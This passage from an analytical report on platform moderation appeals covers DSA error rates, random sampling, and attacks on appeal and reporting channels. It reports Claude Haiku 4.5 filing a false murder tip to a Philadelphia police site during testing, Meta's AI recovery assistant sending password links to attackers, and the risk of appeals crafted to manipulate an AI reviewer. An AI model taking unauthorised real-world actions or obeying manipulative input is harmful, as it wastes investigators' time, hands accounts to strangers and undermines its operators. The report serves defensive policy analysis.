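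Platforms' transparency reports are uneven in quality. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the eight largest social platforms' reports for late 2025 with the Commission's public database of moderation decisions and found problems with the data of all eight. LinkedIn reported 4 million actions under its own rules but sent only 150,000 to the database. Platforms also revise their figures. Snap published its report in February and replaced it in April with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

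AI companies will be harder still to compare. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, so nobody can match its figures to the company's worldwide totals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions, so dividing appeals by suspensions would include people who had never lost access. More data should follow, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT's first report with the extra detail required of the largest services is due within six months of that.

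### When high and low rates mislead

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. But the law also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and those figures lead to very different conclusions. The table below estimates how many of each platform's actions under its own rules were wrong by multiplying the number of actions by the error rate that its reported precision implies.

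| | Actions | Reported precision | Implied mistakes | Complaints reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 259 million | 97.6% | 6.2 million | 7.1 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 228 million | 96% and 97% | 8.6 million | 5.5 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 30 million | 86.4% | 4.1 million | 0.7 million | 10% |

TikTok has the highest reported precision of these companies and YouTube the lowest, but ranking them from lowest overturn rate to highest exactly reverses that order. A reader who used overturn rates to find the most careless platform would therefore pick TikTok, despite its reported precision.

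The comparison is rough. The precision figures cover automated moderation, while the counts also include some human decisions. YouTube's complaints may include disputes about advertisements, but the count of its actions used here excludes them. Some of the complaints also come from people whose reports of other users' posts the platform had rejected.

TikTok's figures are still not fully consistent. Even if users had successfully appealed every one of its 6.2 million implied mistakes, about 900,000 reversals would remain unexplained. Some of these may concern rejected reports or decisions from the previous half-year, and some may have restored posts that did break the rules. TikTok's precision may also be lower than it reports.

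YouTube's low overturn rate of 9.6% could mean that its reviewers reject good complaints. Its own figures partly support this, since they imply 4.1 million mistakes and it reversed only about 0.7 million decisions. But YouTube also receives more complaints relative to its actions, at least 9 for every 100, compared with 6 or 7 at the other two companies. It suspended about 1.5 million users for clearly unfounded complaints, so many of the complaints it rejects probably have no merit. Both explanations may be true, and the overturn rate alone can't show how much each contributes.

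The very high reversal rates at shopping services probably have a different cause. A marketplace may remove a listing because a safety certificate is missing and restore it when the seller uploads one. This is closer to recourse than to a successful appeal, because the removal was correct and the seller fixed the problem. SHEIN's 93.5% reversal rate would be a sign that the process works if most of its removals were like this, but it would be alarming if the company's classifier were mistaking ordinary shoes for counterfeits.

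Meta's figures give a rough idea of how much more likely people are to appeal when a removal was wrong. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates from samples that about one in ten removals worldwide was a mistake. Yet Facebook and Instagram reversed their decisions in about 36% of EU complaints. If their reviewers were always right, people whose content was wrongly removed were about five times as likely to complain as people whose content was correctly removed. With the higher precision Meta reported under the DSA, they were about 14 times as likely. If Claude users behaved the same way, Anthropic's 42,000 reversals would imply between 95,000 and 260,000 wrongful bans. This is only a guess, because people who lose an account have a stronger reason to appeal than people who lose a post, and Anthropic's reviewers surely miss some mistakes.

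A better channel can lower the overturn rate. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announces that Meta will make its complaint system easier to reach. Suppose 100 people complain now and 36 win, and a simpler form brings in another 100 people with weaker cases, of whom 15 win. Meta would then correct 51 decisions instead of 36, but its overturn rate would fall from 36% to 25.5%. A regulator who rewarded high overturn rates would object to the simpler form, and one who rewarded low rates would approve of it only because the added complaints were weaker.

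### Why platforms lose outside

Platforms appear to do much worse when users go to an out-of-court body. In the second half of 2025, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that internal reviewers may favor their employer. It doesn't mention default decisions, which platforms lose because they didn't supply the disputed content.

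Defaults probably account for most of the difference. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 72% of its decisions by default. It found against platforms in 88% of all decisions, but in 59% of those where it could look at the content. Among the suspended-account cases where it could do so, the share was 35%, based on fewer than 150 cases. This is the best outside evidence on account bans in these figures, and it suggests fewer wrongful suspensions than the headline rate does. But it isn't an error rate for bans either, because users chose which disputes to bring, and platforms chose, or were able, to document only a few of them.

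The increase over time is just as hard to interpret. The European Commission reports that out-of-court bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025. The rate rose to 85.5% six months later, but this doesn't necessarily mean that platforms made worse decisions. The rise may reflect disputes about suspended accounts, which began to reach Appeals Centre Europe only in June 2025 and mostly end in default.

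### Checking decisions nobody appealed

Measuring the error rate requires taking a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed and having people decide those cases from scratch. Because the sample is random, which cases people review doesn't depend on who had the time, confidence or account access to complain.

Suppose Anthropic drew 2,000 accounts at random from the 11 million whose owners didn't appeal, and reviewers found that 60 of the bans were wrong. That would be an error rate of 3%, with a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points, which implies roughly 250,000 to 410,000 wrongful bans among the 11 million. At the $20 per review used in the earlier example, having two people look at every sampled account would cost $80,000. Anthropic would also need a smaller sample of the bans people did appeal, because its first reviewers may have upheld some wrongful bans and reversed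 some correct ones.

To avoid automation bias, the reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's score or know that Anthropic had banned the account. They would soon guess this if every file came from a banned account, so Anthropic should mix in accounts that the classifier had passed. With enough of these, Anthropic would also learn how many violations the classifier misses.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem here than in an appeal, because most of the sampled bans are likely to be correct. If the true error rate is 3%, the same invented reviewer, who recognises 80% of wrongful bans but mislabels 5% of correct ones, will report

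$$0.8 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 97\% \approx 7.3\%,$$

and about two thirds of the "errors" will be the reviewer's own. Meta reduces this problem in its measurements of removed posts by sometimes having two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. If three such reviewers made unrelated mistakes, the reported rate would fall from 7.3% to 3.4%. Real reviewers share some of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The company can measure what remains by slipping in cases whose right answer it already knows.

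The sample also has to cover each kind of violation separately. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts for spam in a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose reviewers found that 200 million spam removals had an error rate of 5% and 8 million violence removals had an error rate of 30%. The combined error rate would be about 6%. Anyone who applied that rate to the violence removals would estimate 480,000 mistakes when the real number was 2.4 million. Anthropic would need separate samples for misuse, age and location for the same reason.

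When cases are sampled also affects the measured error rate. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A sample drawn on one day each quarter would probably have missed the bug or, if drawn while the bug was active, made the whole quarter look much worse than it was. Sampling some cases every day avoids both problems.

Among the companies discussed here, Meta comes closest to this test with its precision figures, but they measure removed content, so they don't give an error rate for closed accounts. Meta also picks the sample, labels it and publishes the result. The DSA already requires annual independent audits of the largest platforms, and an auditor could draw the sample and hire the reviewers.

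Even a well-run sample will miss mistakes that only the user can reveal. A reviewer who opens the file of an adult banned as a minor may see childish messages and agree with the ban. The company could write to a few hundred people in the sample, at an address outside the banned account, and ask for anything that might clear them. Not everyone would answer, so the replies would still be somewhat self-selected. But the company would know whom it had asked, whereas with ordinary appeals it doesn't know which users never found the form.

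## How reporting and appeal channels are attacked

A spammer whose account a platform rightly closed wants the same thing as an English teacher whose account it closed by mistake, and both will use the appeal form to get it. Making the form easier to find and its rulings harder to ignore helps them both. The security argument against a separate channel starts from this problem:

1. A channel for correcting errors must accept people whom the system distrusts.
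2. It must be able to undo the system's decisions.
3. So anyone who captures the channel gains the power to undo those decisions.

Capturing a channel means getting it to act on a false claim through deception, bribing its staff or exploiting a bug.

People who want a real right of appeal can't easily reject either premise. Without the first, the channel would be useless to people the classifier wrongly flagged, and due process requires the second.

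Attacks on the channel are a reason to keep it behind the classifier, as some people propose, only if separating the two is what makes the attacks possible.

Attackers can similarly abuse reporting channels to get something removed. Under the American copyright law described earlier, a false claim can keep a rival's video offline for about two weeks, even if the uploader objects at once.

Attackers often combine several methods. They pose as the owner of an account, or invent an emergency that leaves no time for checks. They can also send so many messages that staff can't read the honest ones. If an AI model reviews appeals, an attacker can write an appeal meant to manipulate the model. Someone who can appeal repeatedly may learn from the rulings roughly what the filter blocks.

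### Instagram's recovery assistant

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that in March 2026 Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with an assistant that could reset passwords as well as give advice. Meta introduced the assistant to help people who had lost access to their accounts or been penalized by mistake, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*.

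When a company resets a password by email, it sends a link to an address and lets whoever opens the link choose a new password. Opening the link proves only that the person can read mail at that address, which is evidence that they own the account only if the address was already registered to it.

In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta explains that when someone supplied an address that had never belonged to the account, its system sent a password-reset link there instead of rejecting the request. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

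The attacks began around 17 April, according to the filing in Maine described in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). Meta discovered the flaw about six weeks later, on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions were by then circulating on the messaging service Telegram, and that over that weekend hackers had put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account and on the account of a senior Space Force official. Meta says it disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the outstanding links. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again.

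A daily count of reset links sent to addresses that didn't already belong to the account could have exposed the problem much sooner. The system was supposed to reject every such address, so any count above zero meant that the check had failed.

Meta and outside experts disagree about the assistant's part in this. Meta told Nebraska that the assistant "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Experts who spoke to Reuters described the attack as prompt injection, in which someone gives a model text that makes it do something its operator didn't intend. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links. Meta has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, since it had just begun selling AI agents to businesses for customer service. But the explanation fits the messages that hackers published, which were plain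 requests with no tricks in them.

Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That criticism is fair under either explanation, because even if hackers did manipulate the assistant, a working check outside the model would have stopped the link from going to a stranger's address.

### How many accounts the hackers took

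Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 accounts. This is probably a maximum, though press reports differ. Whittaker writes "at least", while The Decoder uses both "at least" and "up to" in the same article. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some of the people who reset passwords through the tool may have been the real owners. Meta presumably used the same method for the national total.

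A few days later, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported a larger number, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, citing internal Meta documents. Hackers breached 20,000 of these and took the usernames of more than 3,500. Some of the hackers were after short usernames, which can be worth a lot of money.

The two totals are consistent because Meta's filing counts only accounts that someone probably entered. The article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Most likely, the system sent a reset link but the attacker never got in, because the owner used two-factor authentication or the attacker didn't use the link in time. If so, about four in ten of the affected accounts were not taken over.

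Meta says two-factor authentication kept the attackers out. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published the method said the same, and they had no obvious reason to protect Meta's reputation. But Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, reported losing an account that had two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* says she lost it after Meta had announced a fix. The article also relays claims from Telegram that Meta had only removed a button and left the flaw in place.

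Nobody has publicly confirmed these claims. Wong may have fallen victim to a different attack, or Meta may have missed a second flaw. Meta's count of 20,225 includes only accounts without two-factor authentication. If attackers did get past that protection, the total number of accounts they took could be higher.

Wong told Reuters that getting an account back took five to ten minutes, but other victims told 404 Media that they could not escalate the problem to a person.

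Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, according to the internal documents. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's statement that Meta disabled the support tool, unless the paused experiment was the part of the tool with the faulty check. Meta also told Isaac and Tan that in 2025 its automated support agents had increased by 30% the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. If that is accurate, closing every automated route would have left many victims of ordinary account theft, and some victims of this breach, without help.

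### Forged emergencies

American police normally need a subpoena, a warrant or another legal order to get a customer's data from a technology company. When someone's life may be in danger, they can send an emergency data request instead. SecurityWeek describes these as requests for when there is no time to get a subpoena. American law allows but doesn't require a company to release data in an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of death or serious injury.

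This escalation channel lets a police officer whom the company has never dealt with ask it to set aside its usual rules, and an employee has to decide quickly whether to do so.

Criminals exploit emergency data requests by breaking into police and government email accounts. Krebs on Security (2024) describes a growing market for such accounts, which buyers use to send fake subpoenas and data requests. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned companies and police forces about the trend. The method was already in use in 2021, when Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police, according to a March 2022 Bloomberg report.

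A fake emergency data request looks genuine when it comes from a real police address. Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake Emergency Data Requests used to acquire PII* points out that the system relies on implied trust that only authorised staff can send these requests. As with Instagram's reset links, an email address was treated as proof of who was asking. Here, though, the address did belong to the police, so checking it against a list of police addresses wouldn't have helped.

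False urgency then discourages the employee from checking further. The Paypers reports that some forged requests claimed a person would suffer greatly unless the company handed over the information. Some attempts got companies to give out usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, while others failed.

An employee who doubts an emergency request for customer data can approve it or insist on a court order. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 such requests are forged. Approving all 1,000 exposes 50 customers, some of whom may be hiding from a stalker. Insisting on a court order every time protects those 50 but delays help in 950 real emergencies. Criminals rely on the fact that most people would rather approve a forged request than learn that a child died while they waited for a judge.

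Urgent appeals create the same pressure on a smaller scale. A shop that loses its account the week before Christmas has good reason to demand a same-day answer, and a fraudster can copy its message word for word.

### Volume and the end of curl's bounty

A message can do damage even if nobody believes it. curl, a free program for moving data across networks, is installed on billions of devices. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

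Then AI made plausible reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's submissions looked like AI-generated junk and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability, down from above 15% in earlier years. A typical junk report described a flaw in fluent technical language, sometimes citing code that didn't exist.

Someone has to read such a report closely to find out that it is wrong. Stenberg wrote that each report took up three or four members of a seven-person security team, each of whom spent between half an hour and three hours on it. If three people spend an hour each on every report, 100 reports take 300 hours. The team then spends 20 hours for each vulnerability it finds if 15 of the reports are real, and 60 hours if five are.

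In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl's bug bounty would end that month. People could still report flaws, but curl would no longer pay them. He wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not a machine had written them.

Most of these people were probably trying to earn a reward rather than to harm curl, and they had little to lose if they were wrong. But an attacker could have deliberately produced much the same effect to keep curl's maintainers from noticing a real flaw.

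Rejecting everything written with AI would have been a mistake too. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and the maintainers fixed dozens of bugs as a result. They could tell his list from the junk only by checking whether the faults were real.

### A false tip about a murder

Public reporting channels can also receive false information when nobody intends to abuse them. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

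Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They had reason to be angry, because detectives who believed the tip could have questioned an innocent person.

The spam label kept the damage small in this case. But real witnesses may also write awkwardly and leave out details, so a filter strict enough to catch every machine-written tip would probably discard some of theirs. One false tip is a nuisance, but if thousands of AI agents made the same mistake, detectives might stop paying much attention to the site, and witnesses who were afraid to call would lose a way to report what they saw.

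### Was separation to blame?

If separation from a classifier caused these harms, putting the channel back behind the classifier should have prevented them.

| Case | What the channel let people skip | What a false message could do before anyone verified it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram recovery | The password | Give a stranger control of an account |
| Emergency police requests | A legal order | Expose a customer's data |
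| curl's bounty | Nothing | Use up maintainers' time |
| Philadelphia tip site | Nothing | Use up police time |

These channels show what makes a channel dangerous, but they are only indirect evidence about appeals against a classifier, because none of them existed to challenge one.

In the Instagram breach, attackers exploited the assistant's ability to reset a password without confirming who was asking. A classifier looking for forbidden content would not have flagged a polite request for help. An identity check would have stopped the same requests, even with the assistant entirely separate from Meta's moderation software.

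The emergency requests come closer to supporting the security argument. Police use this channel to avoid waiting for a legal order, and that shortcut gave attackers an opening. But the shortcut is the purpose of the channel, and companies failed by accepting an email address as enough proof in place of the order. A company could release data just as quickly to police it had verified by other means.

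The trouble at curl came from accepting reports from strangers, which also let in junk, and not from giving unverified reports power. A maintainer had to check each report before it could change any code, and the checking exhausted the team. The Philadelphia site had a milder version of the same problem. A filter at intake can help, and requiring every channel to be free of automated screening would make such floods worse. Using the same classifier that the sender is complaining about is a different matter, since it is likely to repeat its original mistake.

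An appeals assistant for banned accounts would repeat Meta's error if it restored an account whenever someone uploaded what looked like a receipt, without checking it. Sending every appeal to a small team of experts might instead repeat curl's error.

### The security side's reply

A security engineer could accept all this and still object to separate channels. "Just verify people" is easy advice to give after a breach. Every extra route into an account needs its own checks, and somebody has to write and maintain them. If each route independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of $n$ routes does is

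$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

or about 10% for five routes and 18% for ten. An attacker needs only the weakest one. Meta itself blamed code separate from the assistant, and after the breach it began to review similar recovery routes across its platforms.

This is a good argument against building many routes, but not against having one independent of the classifier. It also suggests that a separate appeal channel should use the same well-tested identity check as the rest of the service, because writing a new one could introduce new mistakes.

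The people who most need a recovery channel are often those who can't pass the normal check. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta promised to compare the email address with existing account information before any reset. That check would have stopped these attacks, but it will also turn away an owner whose old mailbox no longer exists, unless Meta offers another way to prove ownership.

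Verification therefore has its own false positives. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 recovery requests a day and 200 of them come from thieves:

| | Owners let in | Owners turned away | Thieves let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check | 8,330 | 1,470 | 2 |
| Loose check | 9,604 | 196 | 40 |

With these invented figures, the loose check helps 1,274 more owners a day but gives 38 more accounts to thieves. That might be worthwhile if the accounts contain holiday photographs, but it clearly isn't if one of them can post in the name of the White House.

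Regulators are pushing Meta to help more owners recover their accounts. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2026 because so many people had complained that they couldn't recover theirs. Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published on 3 December, promises to make the appeal process for disabled accounts and the recovery route for hacked accounts easier to find. It also promises that appeals will require only necessary and appropriate personal information and steps. These changes are reasonable, but an easy form also helps thieves, and a company that asks for less information has less to verify. Much will depend on what Meta and the commissioner consider necessary.

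Channels staffed by people are vulnerable too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots can be persuaded and tricked, just as human support staff can. Staff can also take bribes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors within a year for improperly taking over users' accounts, in some cases allegedly for money. Some had used Oops, an internal recovery tool that Meta intended for cases such as helping employees' friends and relatives. Attackers can therefore pay to exploit the same kind of personal connections that help a few wrongly banned users recover their accounts.

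A company can best address the security concern by deciding separately whether the person appealing owns the account and whether the penalty was right. It can use its ordinary identity checks to confirm ownership and still give the case to a reviewer who never sees the classifier's score. The English teacher and the spammer would both have to prove that they owned their accounts. Both could do so, and the reviewer would then decide which of them had broken the rules. A mistake by the reviewer might restore one spammer's account, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a stranger's.

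This answer fails when the dispute is about identity. This happened to Noah, whose Google account looked like a bot's, and it happens to adults whom a classifier mistakes for children. If the company's identity check relies on the same signals as the disputed decision, it will reject these people again. They need some other proof of who they are, such as a document or a phone number, and a thief will try to forge or steal that too.

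## Exemptions from the classifier and how to limit them

Security engineers sometimes object that a separate appeal channel lets people get around the classifier. Whether it does depends on what the company exempts. An exemption is a rule that lets through a message, a person or an action that would otherwise be blocked, and the risks differ greatly between these three.

| What is exempt | Example | What an abuser could gain |
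|---|---|---|
| A complaint | A complaint reaches a reviewer although it quotes a forbidden phrase | A few minutes of the reviewer's time |
| A person | A vetted security tester can ask questions that the filter blocks for everyone else | Answers to dangerous questions |
| An action | A support tool restores an account without checking who is asking | Someone else's account |

A right of appeal only requires exempting complaints from the filter. Anthropic's filter blocked a question about Git settings from Helton, a security worker. If he complains and quotes the question, the company can deliver his message to a reviewer while keeping his account under the same filter, which would still block the question if he asked it again. If the reviewer agrees with him, the company can correct the filter for everyone who asks about Git, without giving Helton special status. If the reviewer disagrees,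 the filter stays the same.

Camille Hanson, the English teacher whose account Meta closed by mistake, also did not need an exemption for an action. A ruling could have reopened her account while Meta ran its usual checks on her identity and later posts.

Companies also grant the riskier exemptions when nobody has appealed. For example, Meta's support tool sent password links to strangers who had never won a ruling.

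The distinction between messages and actions no longer holds if software that can change accounts processes the complaints, because a message could then cause the software to lift a ban without a reviewer checking it first.

### Passes for vetted security workers

Exempting a person makes sense when a filter should block a request from most people but a few have a legitimate reason to make it. For example, a security tester hired by a bank to break into its network asks the same questions as a thief, and no classifier can distinguish the two from the words alone.

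Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, offers such people three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.) The programme reduces the blocking on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says it will cover new models too. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work, and attest that they meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Individuals need a paid plan and can get only Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new organisation together with the US government.

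Approved testers are exempt from some of the blocking but are still monitored. Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies to them, and by default the company keeps their data to look for misuse and has people review the flags its software raises. It can also narrow or withdraw their access. Defense Access members have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Until then, each key expires after seven days. These rules matter because anyone who steals a key also gets the exemption.

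Data retention burdens honest users. A security firm's prompts may describe a client's unpatched flaws, and the firm may have promised the client that nobody else would keep a copy. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for an earlier version of the programme, excluded organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. Now organisations that already have a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can join without giving it up, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

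The programme's page describes no appeal for applicants whom Anthropic turns down. The company lists possible reasons for rejection: the organisation's main business isn't defence, Anthropic can't confirm who it is, a government might compel it to hand over access, or it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An appeal wouldn't help an applicant rejected because of the country it is in, but an applicant might be able to show that Anthropic had confused it with another company or misread its list of customers. A second reviewer could correct such mistakes without lowering the standard for anyone.

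Anthropic tells approved users who are still blocked to check that their administrator has given them access, they are in the right workspace, and their work falls within their tier. These checks don't help if the fault is Anthropic's. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register from spring 2026, mentions complaints that Claude failed to recognise approved exemptions when people used it through the API. As with the Discord bans, someone had made the right decision but the software didn't carry it out.

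OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Access, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which has tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individuals must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a passkey (a login credential) tied to a physical device. Members without one return to standard access but keep ChatGPT. This penalty is well judged because it removes only the exemption.

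OpenAI also limits the exemption to particular requests. Users of its coding app turn on reduced refusals for a request, and programs that use the model GPT-6.1 Terra get the standard safeguards unless a request specifies otherwise. A tester who spends one hour a day on attack code and seven on ordinary work can therefore be exempt for only that hour. This limits accidents and may make odd behaviour easier to spot. The passkey is the more important protection, because a thief who controls the account could presumably turn on reduced refusals too.

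Neither programme is a substitute for an appeal. OpenAI bases access partly on how much the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it is irrelevant to whether the filter was wrong to block a student's homework.

Passes may make a bad filter harder to fix. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 people a month, and 300 of them are professionals who send most of the useful error reports. If all 300 get passes, the other 700 remain blocked and the company gets far fewer useful error reports.

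### Meta's cross-check lists

Anthropic and OpenAI at least publish their conditions for exemptions and take applications. Meta protected prominent users for years through little-known lists. Under a programme called cross-check, posts from listed accounts got extra human review before Meta could remove them for breaking the rules.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In 2019 one of them, the footballer Neymar, posted nude images of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. The post stayed up for more than a day and drew more than 50 million views. Meta left Neymar's account open, although it would normally have closed an account for this.

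In its December 2022 opinion on cross-check, the Oversight Board found that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts from listed users, and that the posts generally stayed up in the meantime. Meta had described the programme as a way to protect important speech, but the Board thought it was built more directly around the company's business interests.

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to hide the most harmful posts while they awaited review, and to handle business partners separately from people whose speech matters for human rights. It also wanted Meta to publish the criteria for protection, let people who met them apply, and publicly label the accounts of protected politicians, business partners and media organisations.

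In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the 32 recommendations in full or in part. It refused to label the accounts, arguing that labels would make their owners targets. This is a serious concern for a reporter working under a dictatorship, but a weak one for a head of government or a large advertiser, who is already a target.

Meta's mistake was using fame to decide who got a human review before a penalty, not offering the review itself. *Goldberg* gave families on welfare much the same thing. Fame is a poor guide to where a classifier makes mistakes, and a nurse who posts about breast examinations may lose more posts to error than a footballer does. The layers of review that Meta added in 2025 for some removals are closer to the right approach, if they depend on how likely a mistake is rather than on who posted.

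Meta also paid too little attention to what happened during the review. If a post gets 80% of its views in its first two days, a decision on the fifth day comes after most of the harm. A company can base whether a post stays up during review on the kind of violation suspected, hiding suspected intimate images at once but leaving a disputed joke up until someone decides.

### What safeguards cost honest users

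The simplest protection against abuse of an appeal channel is to accept and number every complaint but leave the account unchanged until someone has ruled on it. Honest users have to wait too, and a shop that earns $300 a day through its account loses $2,100 during a week-long review. The company can reduce that loss by restoring low-risk functions during the review, for instance by letting the owner read messages from customers but not send any.

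To confirm identity by a second route, the company checks the claim through a contact the owner registered before the dispute began. If the appeal comes by email, the company sends a code to the phone number on file, so a thief needs control of both. Honest owners who have changed numbers since registering will fail this check. They need a slower alternative, such as a week's wait during which the company writes to every old address and anyone there can object.

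The company should require this identity check before it restores an account, not before it accepts a complaint. Google requires some suspended advertisers to verify their identity before they can appeal, and they can't appeal at all if three attempts fail. If Google's system misreads an advertiser's documents each time, the advertiser loses the chance to have a person review the suspension. Google could instead accept the appeal, decide whether the suspension was right, and verify the owner's identity before restoring the account.

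Rate limits cap how often someone can appeal. Google allows three appeals for each ad and asks advertisers to wait at least 24 hours between appeals for the same ad, according to *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision*. If an advertiser sends too many different appeals in a day, Google may stop processing more. Since July 2026, advertisers have also had to go through customer support to dispute a decision more than six months old.

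Limiting the number of appeals per decision barely affects honest advertisers, but limiting their total appeals does the most harm to those whose ads the classifier has wrongly disapproved most often. If a faulty rule disapproves all 2,000 of a garden shop's ads because they mention weedkiller, an owner who appeals them one at a time looks like a spammer. Google reduces this problem by accepting appeals in batches, though it warns that appealing every ad in an account at once may take longer.

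When advertisers have fixed an ad but their appeal fails or comes back as a duplicate, Google also tells them to stop appealing and make a small edit so that the system reviews the ad again. This may well be faster, but when it works, it leaves no sign that the appeal went wrong.

A fee or deposit makes junk appeals expensive. Suppose a platform asks for $10 with each appeal and returns it if the appeal succeeds. A spammer with a 5% chance of success loses the deposit 19 times, on average, for each account he recovers, so appealing is worthwhile only if an account is worth more than $190 to him. An innocent person with an 80% chance of success has an expected loss of only $2 when she appeals to recover an account worth $1,000 to her.

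A $10 deposit would end appeals over comments, because no sensible person would put down $10 to save a comment worth 50 cents. Some innocent account holders can't spare $10 or have no card the platform accepts, while spammers can pay with stolen cards. In the EU, platforms covered by Article 20 of the DSA can't charge for internal complaints.

British experience with fees is discouraging too. In 2013 the government began charging up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal, partly to deter weak claims. Claims fell by about two thirds, but the share that succeeded didn't rise, which suggests that the fees deterred strong claims as well as weak ones. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they kept people from getting justice.

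### Sorting 100,000 complaints

Software can take some of the work from reviewers, but it can also discard justified complaints. Suppose a company receives 100,000 complaints, 5% of them are justified, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reading them all would take 8,333 hours, or about three months for 17 full-time reviewers. The company installs a filter that discards 80% of the complaints, including 500 of the 5,000 justified ones.

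| | Complaints | Justified | Share justified | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 8,333 |
| Kept by the filter | 20,000 | 4,500 | 22.5% | 1,667 |
| Discarded by the filter | 80,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 6,667 |

The filter saves 6,667 hours and denies 500 people a hearing.

A company with a limited budget has a good reason to use such a filter. With the invented costs used earlier for closed accounts, human review was worthwhile only if more than about one in 18 appealed decisions was wrong. Here one complaint in 20 is justified, so reading every complaint falls just short of that threshold. Among the complaints the filter keeps, almost one in four is justified, which is well above the threshold, compared with one in 160 among those it discards. Filtering may therefore make it worthwhile to employ reviewers when reading everything would not.

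The company should still have people read a random 2% of the 80,000 discarded complaints, because otherwise it wouldn't know about the 500. Reading these 1,600 complaints would take 133 hours, and the sample should include about 10 of the 500. The chance that it includes none is less than one in 10,000.

The company should decide in advance how many justified complaints in the sample would be too many. A better filter that lost only 1% of the justified complaints would deny 50 people a hearing, and about one of them would appear in the sample. If the company reworks the filter whenever the sample contains five or more justified complaints, it will catch the bad filter about 97% of the time and wrongly suspect the better one less than 1% of the time.

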